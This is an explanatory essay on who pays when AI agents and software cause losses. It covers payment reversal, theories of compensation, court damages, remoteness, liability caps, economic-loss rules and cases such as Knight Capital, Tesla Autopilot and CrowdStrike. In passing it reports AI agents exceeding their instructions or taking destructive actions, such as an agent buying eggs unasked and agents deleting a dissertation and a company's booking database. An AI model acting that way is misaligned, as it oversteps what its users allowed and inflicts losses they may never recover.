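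Judging calls one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. In Cordon's example of the secret key, reading a log and posting a summary might each look harmless. Claude saw only the context of the call, which may not show whether the customer had a backup, so a file deletion that is trivial for one company could look the same as one that is disastrous for another.

The irreversible share is much higher when counting tools instead of actions. Waghmare and Sufi listed 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 21 percent of them irreversible. Most of the tools changed nothing, often because they only read information. Of the 203 that did change something, 57 percent were irreversible. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because agents may rarely use the irreversible tools.

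Waghmare and Sufi's labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings, only about half kept their original class. Of the rest, 67 moved to a harder-to-reverse class and six to an easier one. If reviewers thinking carefully about reversibility disagree this much, Claude's quick judgments about strangers' systems could easily be far off.

### How banks reverse payments

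Banks had to deal with mistaken transactions long before AI agents existed. They agree in advance on who can reverse a payment, for what reasons and for how long.

A cardholder who disputes a purchase can ask for a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. US law gives credit-card holders 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error. Both banks have already agreed to the card network's rules, so nobody has to find the merchant and sue. But a chargeback reverses only the payment, so a merchant that has already shipped the goods may lose both the goods and the money.

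In the US, a federal rule called Regulation E separately protects bank transfers and debit cards. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the customer loses at most $50, provided they report the theft within two business days of discovering it.

An agent's mistake may not qualify as an unauthorized transfer under Regulation E, because the customer gave the agent access. Wang and colleagues mention a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. Under the regulation's official commentary, a customer who gives a relative or co-worker access to an account is liable if that person goes beyond their instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. The drafters had people in mind, but a bank could argue that the same rule applies to AI agents.

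Sending money to the wrong account is harder to reverse. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank that used the account number it received is not liable if the number was wrong. It only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The recipient generally has to return a mistaken payment, but English law protects people who have innocently changed their position because of it. Someone who receives £2,000 by mistake and gives £500 of it to charity, honestly believing the money is theirs, may have to return only £1,500.

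Escrow avoids some of these problems by delaying the payment. Researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have proposed holding an agent's fee until someone has verified its work (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). This could suit an agent that writes a report. It doesn't protect the money in a currency trade, because the agent needs that money before anyone can check the result. For such trades, the researchers propose that a third party promise to cover the loss.

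### Knight Capital's trades

Stock exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was clearly erroneous, but they allow much less time than banks do. In 2012, a US trader normally had 30 minutes to ask for a review. Traders buy and sell in quick succession, and each trade may depend on the one before it.

The Knight Capital failure tested these rules on 1 August 2012. Knight, one of the largest traders of US stocks, was using ordinary trading software, not AI. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, a technician failed to copy an update to one of eight servers. That server began running old code that kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While trying to process 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

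Knight's first attempt at a repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, so those servers began running the old code too.

The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks affected. When an error involved 20 or more stocks, the rules allowed it to cancel trades only if the price had moved by at least 30 percent, and few had moved that far. All the other trades stood, even though everyone soon knew they were a mistake.

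The people who traded with Knight had good reasons to want the trades to stand. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at $10.00 that morning and sold them to Knight at $10.50, making $500, and the price had fallen to $9.50 by the time the exchange reviewed the sale. If the exchange had cancelled it, the trader would have been left holding shares worth $500 less than they cost. The cancellation would have helped Knight by making a trader who had done nothing wrong pay for part of Knight's mistake.

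## Which losses can money replace?

Money makes a victim whole when it can buy back what they lost, or something that serves them just as well. Knight lost money, so a payment of the same size would have repaired the loss almost exactly. If an agent wipes a family's only photographs or steers a car into someone, money can help the victim in other ways, but it can't buy what they most want back.

### The same ends or different ones

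*Theories of compensation*, a 1989 essay by the philosopher Robert Goodin (Goodin, 2010), distinguishes payments that give people new means to the same ends from payments that give them different satisfactions instead. An artificial leg helps someone who has lost a leg to go on walking. A Mediterranean cruise offers someone whose relative has died a different kind of pleasure. Even if the cruise left the mourner as happy as before the death, they would be, in Goodin's phrase, "differently off".

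An agent that deletes files can cause both losses that money can replace and losses that it can't. A student whose dissertation disappears, as reportedly happened to one Cursor user, could use compensation to fund another six months of study and write it again. Someone who loses the only recordings of a dead parent's voice couldn't use compensation to replace them.

Many economists would argue that if a person is indifferent between two bundles of goods, it doesn't matter which one the person ends up with. Goodin replies first that people's lives go better when their projects fit together over time, which a forced change of projects disrupts, and second that the victim never agreed to the exchange. If someone sold your house without asking, you would have a complaint even if they got an excellent price that you would have accepted if asked. The second reply seems stronger because, as Goodin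 concedes, some people like to change direction often.

Goodin was writing mainly about governments that impose losses on purpose. He did not oppose paying people for things they can't replace, because he thought a poor remedy was better than none. He objected to treating the payment as permission to cause the loss. On his view, a government could pay a soldier's widow £100,000, but it should not use that figure when deciding whether to buy flak jackets. A company that tested its delivery robots less because it had budgeted for the injuries would be open to the same objection.

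When a British commission was choosing a site for a third London airport, it asked householders what sum would be just enough to compensate them for moving away, and 8 percent said that no sum would. Goodin thinks they meant that money could not replace the friends they would leave behind. He doubts they meant that £5 million for a £5,000 house would leave them worse off overall.

In practice, compensation schemes mostly cover financial losses. Goodin cites an Oxford survey from the 1970s of 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in the UK. Only four or five of these paid anything for pain or lost abilities. The rest covered lost income and extra expenses.

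### A test for full compensation

Economists have a way to state exactly when a payment is large enough. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, studied goods that have no perfect substitute on the market, such as family snapshots, a pet, good health or the life of a spouse. They used utility, a number that represents how well off a person is by their own preferences. If the person has wealth w, full compensation is the sum C for which:

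utility when injured, with wealth w + C = utility when unharmed, with wealth w

If no sum satisfies the equation, Cook and Graham treat C as infinite.

A person with w dollars might have a utility of 100 − 1,000,000/w when unharmed. With $50,000, their utility is 100 − 20, or 80. More money always helps this person, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no amount raises their utility above 100.

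Suppose an agent causes a moderate injury, after which the person's utility at wealth w is 85 − 1,000,000/w. To return them to a utility of 80, compensation C must satisfy 1,000,000/(50,000 + C) = 5. Their total wealth must then be $200,000, so C is $150,000.

Now suppose the injury is severe and utility falls to 70 − 1,000,000/w. Even a billion dollars would leave the person just short of 70, and no finite sum would get them back to 80. This harm is uncompensable in the strict sense, even though it isn't infinitely bad, because it takes away more utility than money can add.

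The answer also depends on how rich the victim was. Someone with $25,000 starts at a utility of 60. After the same severe injury, $75,000 would bring them back to 60, because money makes a large difference to someone who has little. The equation compares the injury with what money can do for that victim, so it is a poor guide to how serious the injury is or how much respect the victim is owed.

Cook and Graham also used the term "ransom" for the most a person would pay to avoid the loss. In the example, the person with $50,000 would pay up to $30,000 to avoid the severe injury. They can't pay more than they own, however much they dread it. A defendant who calculated what the victim would have paid to stay healthy would therefore get a much smaller figure than the amount needed to make the victim whole.

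### The price of a small risk

Governments often put a dollar figure on preventing a death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not a sum they have agreed to accept in exchange for their lives. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a crash barrier that lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The barrier would prevent one death on average, and the group would pay $10 million for it, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million.

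A small risk of the severe injury above can have a modest price, even though no sum would compensate for the injury itself. Suppose the person with $50,000 is offered a payment in advance, to keep whatever happens, for accepting some chance of the injury. Since the injury lowers utility by 30 points at any level of wealth, a payment of x is just enough when 100 − 30 × risk − 1,000,000/(50,000 + x) equals 80.

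| Risk of the severe injury | Payment needed in advance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $75 |
| 1 in 10 | $8,824 |
| 1 in 2 | $150,000 |
| 2 in 3 or higher | No sum is enough |

If 1,000 people each accepted $75, they would receive $75,000 in total, and on average one of them would be injured. But giving that person the full $75,000 would only bring their utility to 62, below the 80 they started with.

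Cook and Graham proved more generally that, for irreplaceable things people value more as they get richer, the figure used to price small risks lies above the ransom and below full compensation. In the example, $75,000 lies between $30,000 and infinity. The proof assumes that people can buy insurance at fair odds, which they rarely can. The ordering still explains why regulators can sensibly use the value of a statistical life to choose crash barriers, and why a court can't make a dead person whole by awarding that amount.

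Death is also a special case because the dead cannot spend money. People can value a payment for their own death only while they are alive, for what they expect it to do for others. Cook and Graham mention the economist E. J. Mishan's argument that a destitute parent might accept death in return for enough money to save the rest of the family. The same person would probably refuse any sum if they had nobody to provide for.

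### How courts price pain

Courts have to set damages even when no amount is correct. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of United States law, treats financial losses differently from bodily harm and distress. Damages for a financial loss are meant to put the person in a financial position equivalent to the one they would have had without the harm. For bodily harm, the Restatement says that "the law cannot restore the injured person to his previous position" and that there is no scale for measuring suffering. The award only has to correspond very roughly to the suffering.

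In a typical American injury trial, lawyers prove medical bills and lost earnings with documents and expert testimony, and the jury then chooses a sum for pain. A judge can reduce that sum if it is far too high. In England, judges set the sum, using published ranges based on past awards.

In *Compensation and Commensurability*, Radin (1993) discusses proposals to give American juries similar ranges. One used an insurers' nine-level severity scale, running from fright to death, with the loss of a limb at level six and paraplegia at level seven. The proposal's backers found that severity on this scale explained about two-fifths of the variation in reported damage awards. Ranges would make awards more consistent, but the usual award for a lost limb could still be wrong. Radin also points out that pain need not rise with severity, since death and perhaps severe brain damage end it.

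Radin suggests that payment for an injury can serve as redress rather than as a match for the loss. In redress, the wrongdoer gives up something important and the community shows that it takes the victim's rights seriously. Money suits this purpose because people care about it so much, and it may be the only important thing a company can give up.

This is a good account of what many victims seem to want, and it explains why an award can be worth having even when nobody thinks it equals the injury. But it doesn't provide a way to decide how large the award should be. An amount that is a serious acknowledgement from a café may be trivial from a large AI developer. The victim also remains injured after the company acknowledges the wrong.

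Some economists would drop payments for pain. The law professor Alan Schwartz argued that buyers pay for such awards through higher prices, so the law in effect makes them buy insurance against pain. People don't buy that insurance when they have a choice, and Cook and Graham's model gives a reason. In the example above, an extra dollar is worth the same to the person whether they are injured or healthy, as long as their wealth is the same. They would therefore insure only their medical bills and lost earnings. Cook and Graham concluded that full compensation for serious injuries was inefficient.

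Radin offers a different explanation for the missing insurance. People may refuse to buy it because they don't want to treat their own suffering as something that money replaces. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart, because both predict that nobody buys the policy. Schwartz's argument also fits strangers badly. Someone who buys a robot might be said to pay for the insurance in its price, but a pedestrian whom the robot knocks over bought nothing. (A separate argument for paying, which Judge Richard Posner has made, is that companies would otherwise take too little care.)

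### How courts price death

When someone dies, American law generally allows two claims. A survival claim belongs to the dead person's estate and covers what they could have claimed themselves, including for pain before death. A wrongful-death claim belongs to close relatives and covers their own losses. Traditionally, this meant only lost financial support, though Radin notes that many states now also allow payment for lost companionship. Under the traditional rules, neither claim compensates for the loss of life itself.

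The law in England and Wales is more explicit about how little the payment is meant to do. Besides compensation for lost financial support, it provides a fixed sum for bereavement, set at £15,120 for deaths from May 2020. Only a few relatives qualify, mainly a spouse or partner, or the parents of a child under 18. The sum is the same however close the family was. This at least spares relatives from having to prove their grief, and nobody could reasonably mistake the sum for the value of the person who died.

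Victims who survive without any awareness are a hard case for both systems. In *McDougald v. Garber* (1989), a woman had been in a coma since being deprived of oxygen during an operation. New York's highest court called it a "legal fiction" that money can compensate for such an injury. It required some awareness before a patient could receive damages for lost enjoyment of life, because otherwise the money could give no comfort. According to Goodin, British practice has been to pay for lost abilities even if the patient will never know. One rationale is that a defendant shouldn't save money by injuring someone so badly that they cannot enjoy an award. That may justify making the defendant pay, but it has little to do with making the patient whole.

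### How people feel years later

A jury that awards money for decades of lost enjoyment has to guess how the victim will feel in ten years. Many people recover some of their former happiness after becoming disabled, which psychologists call adaptation. If they recover nearly all of it, juries may be awarding damages for losses that fade.

The best-known early evidence that people adapt to severe injury is weak. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their current happiness at 2.96 and the comparison group at 3.82. People often cite the study as proof that victims adapt almost completely, though the gap is fairly wide. The researchers also had no record of how happy the victims had been before their accidents.

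Surveys that interview the same people every year solve that problem, because some of those people later become disabled. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) used one such survey from Germany and one from Britain. The German survey included 679 people who became disabled, with an average of about seven years of answers before the disability and seven after. The British survey included 272, with about three and a half years before and five after. In the two surveys, well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop compared with the usual differences between people, and then recovered very little.

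Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) used the same British survey in *Does Happiness Adapt?* but were more optimistic. They estimated that people regained about half of the life satisfaction they had lost after a moderate disability and about 30 percent after a severe one, though they described these figures as illustrative. The two studies analysed the data differently, and it isn't obvious which approach is better. In both, people with lasting disabilities did not, on average, return to their earlier level of life satisfaction.

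The disagreement can determine whether a loss is compensable. The severe injury in the worked example costs 30 points of utility. If the victim regains half of that, the long-run loss is 15 points, the same as for the moderate injury, and $150,000 is enough. If the victim regains only 30 percent, the loss is 21 points. Money can then bring them close to 79 but never to 80, so no sum is enough. The comparison is loose because survey answers are not the same as utility, and it ignores the worst years, before the victim has adapted.

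People also disagree about what adaptation means for damages. In *Illusory Losses*, Cass Sunstein (2008) argued that jurors asked to think about a lost limb focus on the limb and forget the rest of the victim's life, so they overestimate how unhappy the victim will be. On that view, more of the money should go to conditions people don't get used to, such as chronic pain. But Sunstein also thought that a person can lose an ability without losing happiness, and that courts should compensate for that loss of ability.

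In a related argument the same year, Peter Ubel and George Loewenstein pointed out that some patients report being about as happy as healthy people yet would give up a great deal to be cured. This would be hard to explain if happiness were all that mattered to them.

Suppose a keen runner loses a leg to a warehouse robot, spends two miserable years, and then discovers chess. A survey might find the former runner as satisfied as before the injury. But in terms of Goodin's distinction, the runner has given up one set of ends and built another. Most of the effort was the runner's own, and it would be odd to let the robot's owner pay less because of it. Adaptation is a good reason to doubt predictions of lifelong misery, but a much weaker reason to call the loss small.

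### Two crashes

The clearest examples so far of serious injuries in which software played a part come from driving. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

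Cruise settled with the woman its taxi had dragged, and press reports in May 2024 put the sum at between $8 million and $12 million. That much can buy excellent medical care and replace a lifetime's earnings for most people. Because the terms are private, outsiders can't tell how much was for pain, or how much was for the dragging rather than for injuries from the first car that hit her. Cruise also had reasons to settle unrelated to the size of her loss, since regulators were investigating whether it had been open with them about the dragging.

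The other case concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed. The driver is supposed to keep watching the road, so it is less autonomous than Cruise's taxi. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

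In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Dividing by 33 percent gives the jury's valuation of the whole loss, about $59 million for the death and $70 million for the injury. The survivor's larger figure makes much more sense if damages are meant to pay for continuing care and suffering than if they are meant to rank the two losses.

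According to Newsio (2025), Tesla's lawyers argued that the $129 million total should be $69 million at most, which would have cut Tesla's share to about $23 million. A $60 million disagreement is rare over medical bills but possible over pain and grief, because pain and grief have no market price.

Tesla had earlier refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). That was the amount they would accept, after the crash, to give up a lawsuit they might lose. It doesn't measure what anyone would have accepted to go through the crash.

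The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla rather than measure the victims' losses. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that this award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Electrek reported that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million share.

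The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's side, lists Tesla's appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The final amount is still uncertain more than seven years after the crash.

Trials like this are unusual. In September 2026 Tesla settled another lawsuit, over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, according to a Chinese-language report by Ifeng (2026). Most of what companies pay for such deaths is not made public, so the Benavides verdict is a poor guide to the usual amount.

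### When nobody is left to claim

Compensation needs someone to receive it. Radin notes that under early common law, a victim's claim ended when the victim died. Legislatures later created survival and wrongful-death claims to fill that gap, but a wrongful-death claim still requires a qualifying surviving relative.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a house's heating shuts a vent, and carbon monoxide kills a couple and their only child in their sleep. If they felt nothing, their estates have little or no claim for pain. The people with the strongest wrongful-death claims were the other members of the household, who also died. Grandparents might have a claim in some places, and a distant cousin might inherit a claim for damage to the house. If the child had survived, the defendant could have owed millions for the loss of both parents, so the defendant may pay less for killing all three than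 for killing only the parents.

Larger disasters widen the gap. If an agent's actions killed everyone in a remote settlement, friends and colleagues elsewhere might grieve but have no claim. If a catastrophe killed all of humanity, no victim would remain whose utility a payment could restore. Radin's idea of redress would not help either, because it requires a surviving community to acknowledge the wrong and somebody to hear the acknowledgement.

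## Which real losses does the law decline to compensate?

A court may refuse to compensate a living victim who has lost money and can prove the full amount. Judges and legislators set most of these limits on compensation deliberately, often to stop one mistake from producing endless claims. The limits exclude many of the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause, such as missed sales and exposed secrets.

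### Losses that the other side didn't expect

The main limit in contract law comes from *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). The Hadleys ran a flour mill in Gloucester. When its crankshaft broke in 1853, they sent it to Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, and the Hadleys claimed the profits they had lost while the mill stood idle during the delay. A jury awarded them some of the money, but the judges ordered a new trial.

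The first limb of their rule lets a claimant recover losses that arise from the breach in the usual course of things. The second covers losses that both sides could reasonably have expected when they made the contract, given any special circumstances they both knew about. The Hadleys' lost profits met neither test. A mill that sends away a shaft may well have a spare and keep running, and the judges found that the carrier did not know the Hadleys' mill would have to stop. SCL's *Has Promoting Commercial Certainty Made the Law More Uncertain?* reports that a High Court judge later said the limbs are branches of a single rule and often overlap.

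In *Victoria Laundry v Newman* (1949), a laundry's new boiler arrived about five months late. The seller knew the laundry wanted to start using the boiler quickly, so it was liable for the ordinary profits the laundry lost. It was not liable for the unusually high profits on some government dyeing contracts, which it had known nothing about.

In *The Heron II* (1967), a ship carrying sugar reached Basra nine days late, after the price had fallen. The merchants recovered about £4,000 because the shipowner knew that Basra had a sugar market, and such prices often move. Lord Reid thought the loss had to be "not unlikely" to follow from the breach. He contrasted this with tort, where a wrongdoer is liable for a foreseeable type of damage even if it is very unusual. People who make a contract can warn each other about unusual risks before they sign, which someone injured by a stranger has no chance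 to do.

Courts may refuse to compensate even a foreseeable loss because it is too remote. In *The Achilleas* (2008), a charterer returned a ship about nine days late. The owner had already promised the ship to another customer, and market rates had since fallen sharply. The delay let the next customer demand a lower rate for its entire hire, which cost the owner about $1.36 million. The House of Lords awarded only about $158,000, the gap between the charter rate and the market rate for the extra days. According to New Law Journal's *Transfield Shipping Inc of Panama v Mercator Shipping Inc of Monrovia* (2008), the charterer would have owed more only if it had known the special facts before the contract and accepted responsibility for the risk.

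The judges agreed on the result but not on the reasoning, as HSF Kramer (2008) noted. The case summary *Transfield Shipping Inc v Mercator Shipping Inc (The Achilleas)* frames the question as whether foreseeability is a rule the law imposes or an assumption about what the parties intended. Software suppliers would prefer the second answer, because a company that charges $50 a month could then argue that nobody would have expected it to guarantee a customer's entire income.

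Suppose a caterer rents an agent to manage its orders, and the agent wrongly takes the order page offline for two days. The caterer loses $1,500 in profit on ordinary orders. It also loses a job that would have earned it $40,000 in profit, because a film studio gives up trying to book and hires someone else. The caterer has a good claim to the $1,500, but it can probably recover the $40,000 only if the agent's supplier knew about the studio.

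The agent may have read every email between the caterer and the studio, but that probably doesn't help the caterer, because courts ask what the supplier knew when it made the contract, and the agent read the emails later. If the contract renews monthly, the caterer might argue that each renewal is a new contract, though the supplier would reply that its staff never saw the emails.

Some members of IMDA's working group suggested that everyone involved knows agents behave unpredictably, and so may have accepted the risk of surprises. This seems fair when an agent causes an ordinary loss in a strange way. It is much less convincing for the film contract, because a supplier can know that its agent is unpredictable without knowing anything about its customer's most valuable client.

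### Caps and exclusions

Suppliers can also limit their liability by contract. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance for businesses that use agents, says that most technology contracts exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and "consequential" loss. They typically cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid. The firm points out that the excluded losses are the ones a defective agent is likely to cause, for example by mispricing a product or deleting a database.

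English courts have traditionally read "consequential loss" in an exclusion clause more narrowly than people ordinarily use the term, as covering only losses that depend on special circumstances (the second limb of *Hadley*). Under that reading, a shop could still recover its ordinary lost sales, so careful lawyers exclude lost profits by name. Some judges have doubted this reading, and the outcome depends heavily on the clause's exact words.

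Many contracts cap the vendor's liability at the last 12 months' fees. Suppose a shop pays $200 a month for a pricing agent, and the agent lists a $900 laptop at $90 overnight. Customers buy 100 of them. If the shop has to honour the sales, it is $81,000 short, but the cap is $2,400, about 3 percent of the loss. If an exclusion of lost profits also applies, the shop may get nothing.

The shop may have to honour the sales. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a glitch led one trader's software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. A Singapore court held that the trades were binding, because the programmer of the software that profited had not known about the mistake. Whether this reasoning applies to AI agents, which make choices no programmer planned, is still an open question.

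Caps are defensible because a supplier that earns $2,400 a year from a shop can't afford to cover unlimited losses, and the shop knows far more about its own stock and could require a person to approve large price cuts. Clifford Chance accepts that customers often trade weaker protection for a lower price. But it adds that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate, and members of IMDA's group feared that each company would pass the risk along until it reached the end users.

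The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and requires many exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable. Consumers have additional protection against unfair terms. A small business that clicks "accept" on a supplier's terms has less protection, though it may still be able to argue that a clause was unreasonable.

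### The steel that never reached the furnace

A contract's liability caps don't bind someone outside the contract, but that person faces a different problem if the loss is only financial. In the best-known English example, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a nearby steel factory in Birmingham that ran day and night. The electricity was off for more than 14 hours, and workers had to remove a batch of metal, called a melt, from the furnace before it solidified.

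| Spartan Steel's loss | Amount | Did the contractors have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the melt in the furnace | £368 | Yes |
| Profit on that melt | £400 | Yes |
| Profit on four melts that never started | £1,767 | No |

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), according to the text on judy.legal, the contractors admitted negligence and disputed only the amount. The trial judge awarded the full £2,535. The Court of Appeal reduced this to £768 because the remaining £1,767 was pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not flow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. The £768 included £400 of financial loss because it followed from damage to the factory's own metal.

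One of the three judges would have allowed the whole claim, since the contractors could have foreseen both sets of lost profits equally well. His objection is hard to answer on grounds of fairness, since the factory recovered £400 for one melt and nothing for the next four only because of what happened to be in the furnace.

The majority's reasons were mainly practical. Lord Denning observed that power cuts are common and that most people put up with them, while some buy generators or insurance. He thought there would be no end of claims if everyone who lost money could sue. In an earlier cable case, *SCM (United Kingdom) Ltd v W J Whittall and Son Ltd* (1970), the court reasoned that it was better to spread such losses among everyone who suffered them than to put them on one person. A German court likewise warned, in a severed-cable case translated on the University of Texas School of Law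 website, that extending a contractor's duties to everyone affected would protect an unlimited class of people.

The US Supreme Court had already reached a similar position in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the ship was out of use for two weeks. The ship's charterers lost the use of it but did not own it. Justice Holmes held that damaging one person's property does not make the wrongdoer liable to everyone who has a contract with that person.

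California's highest court applied the rule to a much larger accident in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage facility near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses lost many customers, but the court held that they could not sue in negligence for purely financial losses. The plaintiffs had suggested limiting claims to businesses within five miles of the leak. The court saw no principled reason to compensate a shop just inside that line and refuse one just outside it.

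Economists offer another defence of the rule. When a café closes because of a power cut, some of its customers buy lunch down the road, so society loses less than the café does. If the company responsible had to pay for every café's lost profits, without credit for competitors' gains, it would pay more than the total harm. The café's owner still bears the loss, though, and the argument works poorly when every business in an area loses customers at once.

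Legislatures can choose to compensate these losses. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets people claim profits they lose because a spill damages property or natural resources, even if they own none of it. A fishing guide, for example, can claim for a season without clients. The Act addresses the fear of unlimited liability partly by capping damages, though the cap does not apply in cases such as gross negligence. BP agreed to waive the cap after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill. It first estimated that its 2012 settlement with businesses and individuals would cost $7.8 billion, then raised that figure repeatedly. This suggests that the courts had reason to worry about scale, but also that lawmakers can provide compensation for financial losses if they want to.

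Careless statements are an older exception. Lord Denning's example in the *SCM* case was a banker who negligently gives a good reference, causing someone who relies on it to lose money. Jake Moffatt could recover from Air Canada for the same reason. His loss was purely financial, but the airline's chatbot had given him the wrong information directly, and he reasonably relied on it.

### From PocketOS to the people waiting for cars

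The PocketOS deletion, which left car-rental firms without their booking records, shows how these limits work together.

| Who lost out | Who had a contract with them | Main obstacle to full payment |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Railway and Cursor | Any exclusions and caps in the suppliers' terms |
| Car-rental firms | PocketOS | Any cap in PocketOS's terms, and no contract with Railway or Cursor |
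| Renters | A rental firm | The effort of pursuing a small sum, and no contract with anyone else |

PocketOS might try to avoid its suppliers' terms by arguing that the deletion damaged its property, but courts have not settled whether data counts as property. In American insurance disputes, a federal court in Arizona treated data loss as physical damage in 2000, while an appeals court decided in 2003 that data was not tangible property. Even if PocketOS won that argument, a well-written liability cap would also apply to negligence claims.

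The rental firms have a natural claim against PocketOS, because lost bookings are an obvious result of losing a booking database. Against Railway or Cursor, they are in much the same position as the people who had chartered the damaged steamship. In California they could try the exception from *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), which let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays kept it closed, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord. But the builder was working on that particular restaurant, and Railway could reply that it hosts software for many businesses and doesn't know who their customers are.

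A renter who left without a car could ask the rental firm for a refund and the extra cost of a replacement, which is $60 if the original booking was $120 and the replacement was $180. If the renter also missed a day's work worth $5,000, the firm could fairly say it had no reason to expect that loss.

Liability caps can determine who bears most of a loss. Suppose a software company in PocketOS's position has 20 rental firms as customers, and each firm loses $1,500. Each firm pays the software company $100 a month, the software company pays its host $200 a month, and all the contracts cap liability at a year's fees. If no exclusion applies, each rental firm can recover $1,200 and bears the other $300. The software company owes the firms $24,000 in total but can recover only $2,400 from the host. The host therefore bears 8 percent of the $30,000 loss, the rental firms 20 percent and the software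 company 72 percent, even if the host was mostly to blame.

### Delta and CrowdStrike

The largest current test of these rules involves ordinary software that updated itself. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disabled more than eight million Windows devices. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting some 1.3 million customers, and says it lost over $500 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were old and it refused help.

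Delta's contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages, so Delta sued in tort as well as for breach of contract. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike replied that Georgia's economic loss rule stops a customer from turning a broken contract into a tort claim. This version of the rule applies between two parties to a contract, so its purpose is to hold them to the terms they agreed to rather than to prevent claims from large numbers of third parties.

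In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike go ahead. News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) said Delta could pursue much of the lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised what Delta had lost. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had already withdrawn some claims, including one for product liability.

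Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, the trespass claim because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates. A tort claim can survive the economic loss rule if it rests on a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as a legal ban on entering a computer without permission. But she found Delta's general arguments against the rule unpersuasive, noting that two sophisticated companies could have written a contract that avoided it.

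CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any remaining liability in the "single-digit-millions of dollars", which would be less than 2 percent of a $500 million loss. Georgia courts generally won't enforce such limits for a grossly negligent party, so Delta may have to prove something considerably worse than ordinary carelessness to get past the cap. Otherwise it could win what an expert quoted by Security Management called a "nominal victory", with legal costs much larger than the award.

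More than two years after the outage, no court has ruled on how much Delta should get. According to CrowdStrike's filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026, the two sides are still exchanging evidence. CrowdStrike spent about $18 million that quarter, net of insurance, on legal and other costs from the outage as a whole, which is more than its lawyer thinks it could owe Delta.

Passengers have done worse so far. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), travellers asked the US District Court for the Western District of Texas to award them the cost of new flights, hotels and used-up holiday. Their position was much like that of PocketOS's renters, but the court did not address the rule on economic loss. It held that a federal law deregulating airlines blocks state-law claims related to airline services, even against an airline's software supplier. One of its concerns was that suppliers facing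 such claims would charge airlines more.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026) upheld that decision in a single word, "AFFIRMED". The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Delta's passengers have had slightly more success against the airline, as a judge revived some of their claims in January (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

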